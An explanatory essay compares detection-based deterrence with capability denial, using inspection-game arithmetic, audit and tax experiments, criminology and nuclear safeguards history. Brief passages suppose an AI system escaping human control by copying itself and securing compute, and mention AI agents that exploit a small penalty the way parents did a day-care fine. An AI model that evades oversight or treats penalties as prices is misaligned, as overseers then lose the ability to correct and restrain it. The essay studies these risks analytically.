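# Detection and denial as ways to restrain powerful actors

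## Two ways to restrain a powerful actor

Detection and denial are two ways to keep someone who holds power from misusing it. Detection-based deterrence discourages an act by making the actor likely to get caught and end up worse off, as when a tax office audits returns. Capability denial withholds or removes the material, hardware, access or permissions that the act requires, as when a government refuses to sell enrichment equipment to a country it suspects of wanting a nuclear bomb. Most real arrangements combine the two.

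The hard cases involve powerful actors. Power here means the ability to hide, to resist punishment, or to find a substitute for whatever others withhold. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), describes how attackers on computer networks hide by routing their traffic through remote servers in several countries, using non-state groups as proxies, and laying false trails. An actor can resist punishment simply by being able to retaliate. If an actor with money and engineers cannot buy a component, it may build it, smuggle it, or redesign the project to do without it. A state, a large company or a senior official has far more of each ability than a shoplifter does, and some AI systems may come to as well.

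AI is relevant here both as a tool that powerful people may misuse and as a possible powerful actor itself, and writing about it uses a few technical terms. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs an AI system. Analysts measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Because chips differ, they often convert to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training produces model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, often over many steps.

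### Threats, obstacles and missing means

Much of the vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to combine in one framework two ideas that strategists had kept apart. Snyder wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage. Snyder also divided deterrence into punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a painful response, which in Snyder's day was a nuclear one. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that an attempt would probably fail, for instance because the troops on the border could hold their ground.

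A threat to punish an attacker is less believable than a threat to resist the attack on the spot, as Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Punishment would do enormous damage, but the punisher may well hesitate to inflict it on someone who can reply in kind. Resistance does less damage but is much more likely to happen, and an attacker can estimate it fairly easily. NATO faced this problem for decades. Once Soviet nuclear weapons could reach the American mainland, Europeans began to doubt that the United States would use its own on their behalf.

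The line between denial and punishment is blurry, as Snyder admitted, because an attack that fails against a strong defence still leaves the attacker with losses. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) therefore sorts the strategies by whether the defender threatens offensive or non-offensive means, and whether it would use them before or after the unwanted act. In a chapter on counterterrorism in *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), John Sawyer instead separates them by whether they rely on a conditional threat. Punishment takes the form "if you do this, I will do that", while denial's obstacle is there whatever anyone threatens, so Sawyer prefers to call it "dissuasion by denial".

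Deterrence by denial, whatever it is called, is meant to change an attacker's mind, so it works only if the attacker sees the obstacle and judges its strength correctly. In the same collection, Martin Libicki doubts that attackers in cyberspace can do this, because they can learn whether a defence is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it.

Capability denial acts on the actor's means, so the actor's attempt fails even if they misjudge the odds or never consider them. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the underlying contrast between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Force works even on weeds and floods, but a threat requires someone who can see it, has something to lose and controls what happens next. Schelling gives the example of drivers who dispute an intersection by threatening each other with a collision, which does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

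The same instrument can both deter people and physically stop them. Schelling's example is jail, which succeeds as restraint according to how many criminals are behind bars, and as a threat according to how few need to be. A safe can also do both. If a thief looks at it and goes home, that is deterrence by denial, but if the thief drills all night and leaves with nothing, that is capability denial, which doesn't depend on persuading the thief.

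Deterrence presupposes an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and adjusts. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have no effect on an AI system outside human control if it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. They allow that such a system may be unlikely in the near term, but they are not much more hopeful about denial. Open models were close behind the best commercial ones, foreign developers could release what they liked, and it seemed impossible in late 2025 to keep people from learning what AI can teach them.

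### When misuse pays

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) gave the basic model for actors that do calculate. A person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Strategists use nearly the same comparison for states. The usual version, in the encyclopedia entry *Deterrence theory*, compares the probability and severity of punishment with the probability and benefit of success.

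To compare detection with denial, it helps to split those terms a little further. Misuse pays if

sB − C − d·r·L > 0

where s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is the gain from success and C is the effort the attempt takes. The detection probability, d, is the chance that others notice the act and trace it to the actor. The chance that they then respond is r, and L is the loss the response inflicts. A response might be a sanction, a prosecution, an act of sabotage or, for an AI system, shutdown or retraining. Denial lowers s or raises C. Detection raises d.

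If B = 100, C = 10 and L = 200, in whatever unit the actor cares about, and s = 0.8, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 when nobody is watching. If others respond to half of what they detect, r = 0.5 and the expected loss is d × 0.5 × 200 = 100d. The actor therefore expects a net loss from the attempt once d exceeds 0.7.

If r is halved to 0.25, the expected loss becomes 50d, which never exceeds 50 because d cannot go above 1. An actor who knows that others will catch it still expects to gain 20, so hiring more inspectors would not help. Either the response has to become more likely or the loss has to grow, in this example to at least 280.

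Denial lowers the attempt's chance of success, s, or raises C. If s falls to 0.1, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, even if nobody is watching. Raising C from 10 to 80 instead also brings the value to 0. An actor that tries anyway at s = 0.1 fails nine times in ten, but if it can make ten independent attempts, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Partial measures can also deter when combined. If r stays at a low 0.25 and s falls only to 0.4, the attempt is worth 30 before any penalty, and detection deters again once d exceeds 0.6.

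This model is deliberately crude. It treats the actor as indifferent to risk, but Becker showed that an offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that a risk-averse offender does the reverse. The model also lets the actor keep B even after punishment, which fits the theft of a secret better than the seizure of a province. Alexander George's formula for aggression, which Yamashita quotes, counts the benefit only if no one retaliates.

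The terms are also not independent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reproduces the "paradox of penalties", a known oddity of inspection games. Inspection is costly, so in equilibrium inspectors check just often enough to leave a would-be offender indifferent between violating and complying. If the penalty rises, they can check less. The violation rate then depends on the inspectors' costs and rewards and does not change with the penalty. Laboratory experiments partly support this. Higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the theory predicts. So if a legislature doubles L, d may fall, and violations may drop less than the legislature expected, though perhaps more than the theory predicts.

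### What detection needs in order to work

An actor responds to its own estimate of d. Generous and colleagues observe that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker no hope of getting away with it, and they fear that AI could bring weapons with no such signature, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or pathogens that take a long time to show their effects. Even when everyone has noticed an act, people may blame the wrong actor. When someone stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, Nye recounts, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang. Nye still thinks attribution is often good enough to deter, partly because attackers cannot be sure how good the other side's forensics are. Uncertainty can therefore raise an actor's estimate of d as well as lower it.

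Inspectors can estimate d, but they can easily overestimate it. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a fault in any control checked. The chance of finding a given fault is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 0.686 over three annual audits. This calculation assumes the fault stays in the same place, but a strategic violator moves to wherever the checking is weakest. That is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the detection probability of a whole inspection system at roughly that of its weakest part.

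Many rules specify no way to detect a breach, so there is no d to estimate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 90 prohibitions on some use of AI and 24 on some capability. Only about half of the prohibitions on uses and two fifths of those on capabilities name a mechanism for detecting a breach, and naming a mechanism does not mean that anyone operates it.

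Somebody then has to respond. The strategist Fred Iklé asked arms controllers in 1961 what would follow detection, and the question remains open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States still needs a national deterrence strategy, including credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights. In the inequality, r is near zero for a thief who expects no particular response, so d hardly matters.

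A threat to respond is credible when the responder would rather carry it out than do nothing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this to two countries that agree to pause the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. If one catches the other secretly advancing, it can restart its own programme or do nothing. Restarting recovers some strategic position, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible, but it would not be if the figures were reversed.

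Whoever makes the decision must also bear the loss, and the loss must outweigh the gain. Schelling recalls that the bombing of London in 1940 was pure pain for Londoners but mostly a source of inefficiency for Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to coerce. Similarly, if shareholders pay a fine, the executive who gave the order may feel little of the loss.

Gan's payoffs illustrate why the size of the loss matters. Each country gets 2.5 from honouring the pause (before paying for the monitoring), 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and restarts. Because 1.0 is well below 2.5, a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to make cheating no better than compliance. If a country caught cheating still got 2.6, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Deterrence removes the incentive to cheat but not the ability,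 so with a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway, out of misjudgement or desperation, would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

Finally, detection has to come early enough to stop the act or undo its gain. Military planners worry about the fait accompli. In *Deterrence by Detection*, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim fear that China or Russia could seize allied territory before the United States could react, and that the seizure would then be hard to reverse. They propose using a network of existing drones to watch key areas constantly. According to Host (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, the premise is that adversaries are less likely to exploit an opportunity when they know others are watching. Early warning also gives the defender time to move.

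The amount of warning needed can change during an agreement. In Gan's model, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a cheat who starts after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one who starts after two years needs 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore adequate at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country's visible capability has changed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* considers checking in near real time. A cheat would then have to gain a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

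### Why each strategy needs the other

Denial weakens as people smuggle goods, copy files, lend out passwords and invent workarounds, and every success raises s again. Someone has to notice, or the defenders will go on believing in a barrier that no longer exists. If nobody watches for failed attempts, an actor with a one-in-ten chance and unlimited attempts needs only patience to succeed. Model weights are an extreme case, since a single leaked copy can make all the remaining protections irrelevant.

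Inspectors need something scarce to count. They can count chips, unlike intentions or ideas, because chips are physical objects that draw power and sit in buildings. Chips therefore feature heavily in proposals to verify limits on AI. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and confine training runs to audited clusters. Inspectors would learn very little from this if chips were as common as paper.

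Slower growth in the chip supply also gives inspectors more time to find a violation and respond to it. With Gan's baseline inputs, compute doubles every six months and the agreement can hold until about month 19 of the pause. If compute doubles every three months, it can hold only until about month 11, because each new batch of chips shortens the time in which a finding is still useful.

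## How audits change what officials and taxpayers do

The best measurements of how detection changes behaviour come from studies of people far less powerful than a state, such as village officials, taxpayers and street offenders. Researchers can randomly assign audits to such people and compare what they do, which nobody can do with nuclear programmes.

### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. The central government's audit agency normally audited about 4 percent of these projects. After the villages' budgets were final but before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that their projects were certain to be audited.

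To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

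In villages with only the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The audits therefore reduced the apparent theft by a little under a third. The estimate is not very precise. In one version of the analysis the effect shrinks to 4.8 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant, though it stays near 9 points in every version that also counts smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. Villages that auditors visited only after the engineers had taken their measurements improved about as much as villages that auditors had also visited during construction. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the expectation of an audit rather than from corrections auditors made on site.

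Officials still took a lot when they knew that auditors were coming. In the inequality for when misuse pays, the audit rate was 1, but the chance of a painful response was much lower. The auditors do not seem to have been bribed, because villages that scored well on their administrative checklist also had less money missing by the engineers' measure. They reported some problem in 90 percent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender that nobody had put in writing, and a prosecutor can do little with those. Prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. The more realistic penalties were embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and perhaps a lost election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6 percent.

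Some officials also seem to have switched to favouritism in hiring, since the auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village government officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. Only 30 percent of households had such work at all. Olken calls the evidence on hiring suggestive, because officials worried about an audit might have hired relatives they trusted to work hard. The accounts fit a similar pattern, though. Villages overstated quantities, which are hard to check once the rock is in the road, but hardly ever overstated prices, which an auditor can check with any supplier.

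Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Handing out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, probably because workers came to argue for their own pay, while no single villager had as much reason to argue about missing gravel. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because elsewhere local leaders could give the forms to their supporters.

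### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to report more of the income that only they could declare. Neither affected income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority. People evaded tax on well under 1 percent of that income, compared with roughly 40 percent of self-reported income, so there was almost nothing left to correct.

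Third-party reporting gives the tax authority figures from someone other than the taxpayer. If an employee declares a lower wage than the employer reported, a computer can find the mismatch and the authority can collect the tax anyway. This is still detection, with a probability close to 1, but it comes close to denial because it removes the chance to hide the income. The taxpayer cannot keep the money, whatever they think the odds of being caught are, and no auditor has to pick the right return.

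Third-party reporting depends on the third party having no reason to lie. A restaurant owner and a waiter can agree on cash wages that neither reports, and someone rich enough can move money to a bank that reports to nobody. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, matched leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that Scandinavians evade about 3 percent of personal taxes overall, but that the richest 0.01 percent evade about 30 percent. Random audits had largely missed this evasion by the richest. The Danish experiment is therefore good evidence about ordinary employees but much weaker evidence about people who can pay for secrecy.

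Alstadsæter and colleagues also found that people who disclosed their tax evasion under amnesties did not then do more to avoid tax legally, so stopping one way of lowering taxes does not always lead people to use another.

### Being caught and being punished

Criminologists have long debated whether the likelihood of punishment or its severity deters offenders more. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews decades of research and concludes that the certainty of being caught has the stronger effect.

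Early studies compared crime rates and prison sentences across American states. They could not separate punishment's effect on crime from crime's effect on punishment, or deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders locked up. Nagin puts more trust in studies of sudden changes. In Florida, offenders face much harsher courts once they turn 18, but Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that young men do notice the change. Their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by about 5 percentage points, but the crimes they reported committing did not convincingly change.

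Severe punishment had some deterrent effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found that people with two such convictions had about 20 percent fewer arrests than similar people with one. But they estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than preventing those crimes was worth.

Some of the evidence on apprehension comes from events that changed the number of police for reasons unrelated to crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud rose less. In Washington, terrorism alerts brought perhaps 50 percent more police to the area around the Mall, and crime there fell. In one randomised trial, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations and not at others, and calls to the police about crime fell by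 6 to 13 percent.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence persuades people not to attempt it. There is much less evidence that faster responses or better investigations after a crime deter anyone. But an officer standing outside a shop can also stop a robbery, so some of this evidence reflects deterrence by denial as well as fear of punishment.

An obvious objection to the inequality is that getting caught does an offender no harm if nobody responds. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, express this by multiplying the chances of arrest and conviction by the length of the sentence. If police arrest 40 percent of offenders, courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, an offender can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years in prison. If any of the three numbers is zero, the expected sentence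 is also zero.

They argue that many researchers missed the effect of severity because their statistical models added these terms instead of multiplying them. Of the 39 analyses they surveyed, from 33 studies, 28 fitted this explanation. Researchers almost never found an effect of severity when they added the terms, but usually did when they multiplied them.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nagin agrees that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant, and cites an experiment in which the threat of a short time in jail got people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin's claim is mostly about changes to the current American justice system. Adding years to an already long sentence deters little, while people who are arrested can lose their job and their family's respect whatever the judge decides. The US National Institute of Justice's summary of this research for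 policymakers, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), goes too far in stating that certainty deters and "not the fear of being punished".

Nearly all of the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the chance of being caught. As Nagin points out, it doesn't establish that raising the chance of prison after an arrest deters crime. This makes the evidence harder to apply to powerful actors, because it is often uncertain whether they will be punished even after everyone knows what they did.

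### A fine cheap enough to pay

A small penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a small fine for twelve weeks. The number of late parents roughly doubled and did not fall after the fine was removed.

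Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and many probably felt bad about making the teacher wait. With the fine in place, they knew the consequence was a few dollars, and they could think of the teacher's extra time as something they had bought. In terms of the inequality, the centres meant to raise the loss from lateness but instead replaced a vague, partly social loss with a small, definite one. An experiment on AI agents has since found a similar effect.

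A French city introduced fines for late pick-ups without the rise in lateness seen in Israel. It involved parents in planning the fines, explained the burden on staff, and scaled the amount to the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. The two schemes differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered, but parents in the French city had much less reason to see the fine as a cheap childminding fee.

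### Cars that thieves cannot start

Car theft provides one of the better measurements of denial. An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without the right key, so a thief who gets in still can't drive it away. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used Dutch data to compare thefts of cars built before and after the requirement. They estimated that the device cut car theft by close to half, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars.

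How much thieves switch targets depends on how many easy ones remain. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Thieves there moved on to older cars, and total thefts hardly fell for the first few years (Mayhew and colleagues, *Crime as Opportunity*, 1976).

Thieves have since learned ways round immobilisers. Some now steal the keys from the owner's house, and others use radio equipment to relay the signal from a key indoors to a car outside.

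### When a larger penalty changes nothing

Olken set the audit rate in the road experiment. Real inspectors choose their own rate based on what they expect other people to do. The simplest version of the inspection game models this choice with four quantities.

A violator gains B from a violation. If the inspector checks, the inspector always finds the violation and the violator loses L. Checking costs the inspector k, and catching a violation averts harm that the inspector values at H. Assume B is smaller than L, and k is smaller than H.

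If the inspector checks a share p of cases, a violation is worth B − pL. The violator is indifferent when

p = B/L

If a share q of people violate, a check averts qH of harm on average and costs k. The inspector is indifferent when

q = k/H

If inspectors checked everyone, nobody would break the rules and the checks would waste money, but if they stopped checking, everyone would break the rules and checking would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to mix their choices at exactly these rates.

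If B = 100, L = 400, k = 5 and H = 50, inspectors check 25 percent of cases and 10 percent of people violate. If the legislature then doubles the penalty, L, to 800, inspectors need to check only 12.5 percent of cases to leave violators indifferent. But 10 percent of people still violate, because the violation rate is k/H, which does not depend on L. This is the arithmetic behind the paradox of penalties. Halving the cost of a check, k, to 2.5 would halve the violation rate to 5 percent.

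The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to a rate in advance. Michael Maschler worked out this kind of solution for arms-control inspections in 1966. Suppose the inspector announces a rate of 26 percent and has to stick to it. A violation is now worth 100 − 0.26 × 400 = −4, so a potential violator who calculates this will comply. The inspector spends an average of 0.26 × 5 = 1.3 per case. Without the commitment, the inspector loses an average of 5 per case to checks and missed violations. A larger penalty is also useful again. With L at 800, a rate of 13 percent is enough, and the inspector's average spending falls to 0.65 per case.

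A promise to inspect is hard to keep because once everyone complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut the budget. If potential violators expect that, announcing inspections has no effect. A law that fixes the inspection rate can help, as can protected funding or a public lottery to choose who gets inspected. In Olken's villages, the audit agency confirmed the coming audit by letter, then audited one village in each selected subdistrict early on to show it would follow through.

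### What carries over to states and large organisations

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to actors that can hide better and retaliate. Average compliance can also be the wrong measure. A tax office that collects 95 percent of what people owe is doing well, because the missing 5 percent is only lost revenue. But if the offence is building a nuclear weapon, one undetected violator may make the whole system a failure.

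The finding that certainty matters more than severity also needs care when applied to powerful actors, because most of the evidence comes from street crime. NIJ notes that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A large company has lawyers who know them exactly, so the size of a penalty may matter more to it than to a teenager stealing a car. But the company may treat a modest fine as a business expense. The Danish fraud figures from 1944 suggest that a visible police presence probably does little to prevent misconduct in an office.

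The need for someone to act on what inspectors find should carry over to other settings. The Indonesian auditors had the backing of a national government, yet their findings rarely led to prosecution.

The tendency to switch to unchecked methods probably carries over as well, but switching is not inevitable. Most studies of extra policing at high-crime locations found that crime fell there without moving to the surrounding streets, and some found that it fell on those streets too. An inspector should look for switching without assuming that it will cancel the gain.

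Third-party records can help auditors check large organisations if the third party is independent. A corporate group may own both the buyer and the seller in a transaction, and a government can order its own companies to falsify their books. Records held by a foreign supplier are harder for either to control.

A commitment to inspect at an announced rate can deter states too, but only if the inspectors can get to the site. A Danish taxpayer cannot expel the tax authority, but a government can often keep inspectors out, even after agreeing to inspections, by delaying a visit, restricting access to a building, or leaving the agreement.

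## Owning or inspecting nuclear material

In March 1946, before any country had accepted a nuclear inspector, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspectors would not be enough to control atomic energy. US Secretary of State James Byrnes had set up a committee under Dean Acheson that January to study how nations might control it jointly. David Lilienthal, formerly head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants did most of the work.

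A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or of uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can supply material for either power stations or bombs, so finding one does not prove what its owner intends.

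### The plan to take dangerous plants out of national hands

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection provide security, but they gradually lost faith in it. If nations ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to show that a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose, perhaps while its staff were under orders to mislead them. The consultants expected such policing to cause irritation, suspicion and deceit. Other nations would also need clear warning in time to act, and the consultants did not think inspectors could provide it. They wrote that the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves.

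*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore sorted activities by what they could contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator intended. An activity was dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or turning these into weapons. That covered uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were safe. So were some power reactors, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that seized such fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

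The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous and license the rest with only light inspection. This would have made the inspectors' job much easier. If only the Authority were allowed to enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants proposed spreading out plants and stockpiles so that no nation would gain a decisive lead by seizing those within its reach. A seizure would also be impossible to hide. The plan was thus meant partly to deny capability and partly to make a violation slow and obvious.

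The consultants were too hopeful about denatured plutonium. Weapon designers can use plutonium from ordinary power reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, now treats almost all plutonium as usable in a bomb. But the consultants had expected that what counted as safe or dangerous would change. They wanted the Authority to do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff would recognise misuse.

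### Baruch's veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it lacked a penalty for violators, so he added swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson disliked the addition because punishing a great power meant war, whatever the voting rules, and the demand was almost certain to put off the Soviet Union.

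In the inequality for when misuse is worthwhile, Baruch wanted to raise r, the chance of a response. But the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in any body the United States helped to design, so giving up the veto meant letting its rivals decide when to punish it. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A few days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

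The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. It is therefore hard to blame the veto alone, or to know whether the original plan would have done better.

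### Counting kilograms

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to keep nuclear technology secret by making it a crime to pass it on. By the early 1950s all three had the bomb and France was working towards one. In 1954 the United States changed its policy and began exporting reactors and fuel to countries that promised peaceful use and accepted checks, known as safeguards. The IAEA opened in 1957 and made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

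The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made these checks nearly universal. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must place all their nuclear material under safeguards. They may still enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so national governments run the kinds of plants that the consultants of 1946 wanted to take away from them.

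The standard safeguards agreement aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a timely way, and to deter it "by the risk of early detection". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an older edition of the glossary that gives the usual goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

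| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, inside spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
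| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors mostly do accountancy. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. At a reactor, they count fuel assemblies and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Inspectors check random samples, and the IAEA (1983) aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a missing significant quantity, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

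Counting is much harder when the material is a powder, liquid or gas. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, puts the measurement uncertainty at a reprocessing plant at 0.5 to 1 percent. A large commercial plant may handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The uncertainty is 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities, and a patient operator could hide a diversion within it. The IAEA has acknowledged the problem and adds cameras, more frequent partial counts and sometimes resident inspectors at such plants. In 1983, though, it could not calculate how much these measures raised the overall probability of detection.

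Cochran's organisation also thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too large. It estimates that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium.

### A bomb between two visits

Suppose a state holds 25 kg of uranium-235 as highly enriched metal, has prepared everything else for a bomb, and receives inspectors every 30 days. It removes the metal one day after a visit. If converting the metal into bomb parts takes ten days, the parts are ready on day 11. When the inspectors return on day 30, they will probably notice that the metal is missing, but the parts will have been finished for 19 days.

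If the state took the metal on a random day, it would have about a one in three chance of an inspection within the next ten days. It has no reason to pick a random day, however, and by acting straight after a visit it can reduce the chance to zero. Inspectors can fix this by making their visits random instead. If visits average one every 30 days but can come at any time, the chance of at least one in any ten-day period is

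1 − e^(−10/30) ≈ 0.28

or about 26 percent if each visit has a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft. The state can no longer time its way around the inspectors, but the odds are still in its favour.

Detection also has to leave time for a response. The interval between visits, the time to confirm a finding and the time to act on it must together be shorter than the conversion time. Cochran finds it puzzling that the detection goal for metal is a month when the conversion time is 7 to 10 days, and thinks even a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Ten days would not be enough for the IAEA's staff to write their report and its board to take the matter to the Security Council.

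The conversion times assume a state that has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts, which few states could do unnoticed. The times are still plausible, since Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

The IAEA replied in 1983 that a state gained little from a sudden theft, since it knew the next inventory would reveal it. The state could instead leave the NPT legally with three months' notice. Late discovery can deter only if other countries will still punish a state that may by then have a bomb, and the IAEA could not promise that they would. It can suspend a member's privileges and report the member to the Security Council, but it cannot compel anyone. It also noted that governments are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. Any permanent member of the Council can still veto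 a response, which is the problem Baruch tried to remove.

### Iraq, where inspectors watched the wrong buildings

Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Two years later the IAEA said that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations and that the planned inspections would have been more than adequate to detect a diversion of nuclear material from the reactor. By then Iraq had started a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some historians, including Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, think the Israeli attack made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb.

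Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors did not normally enter. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. A defector and American intelligence helped them find trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The programme was about nine years old and had not yet produced enough material for a bomb.

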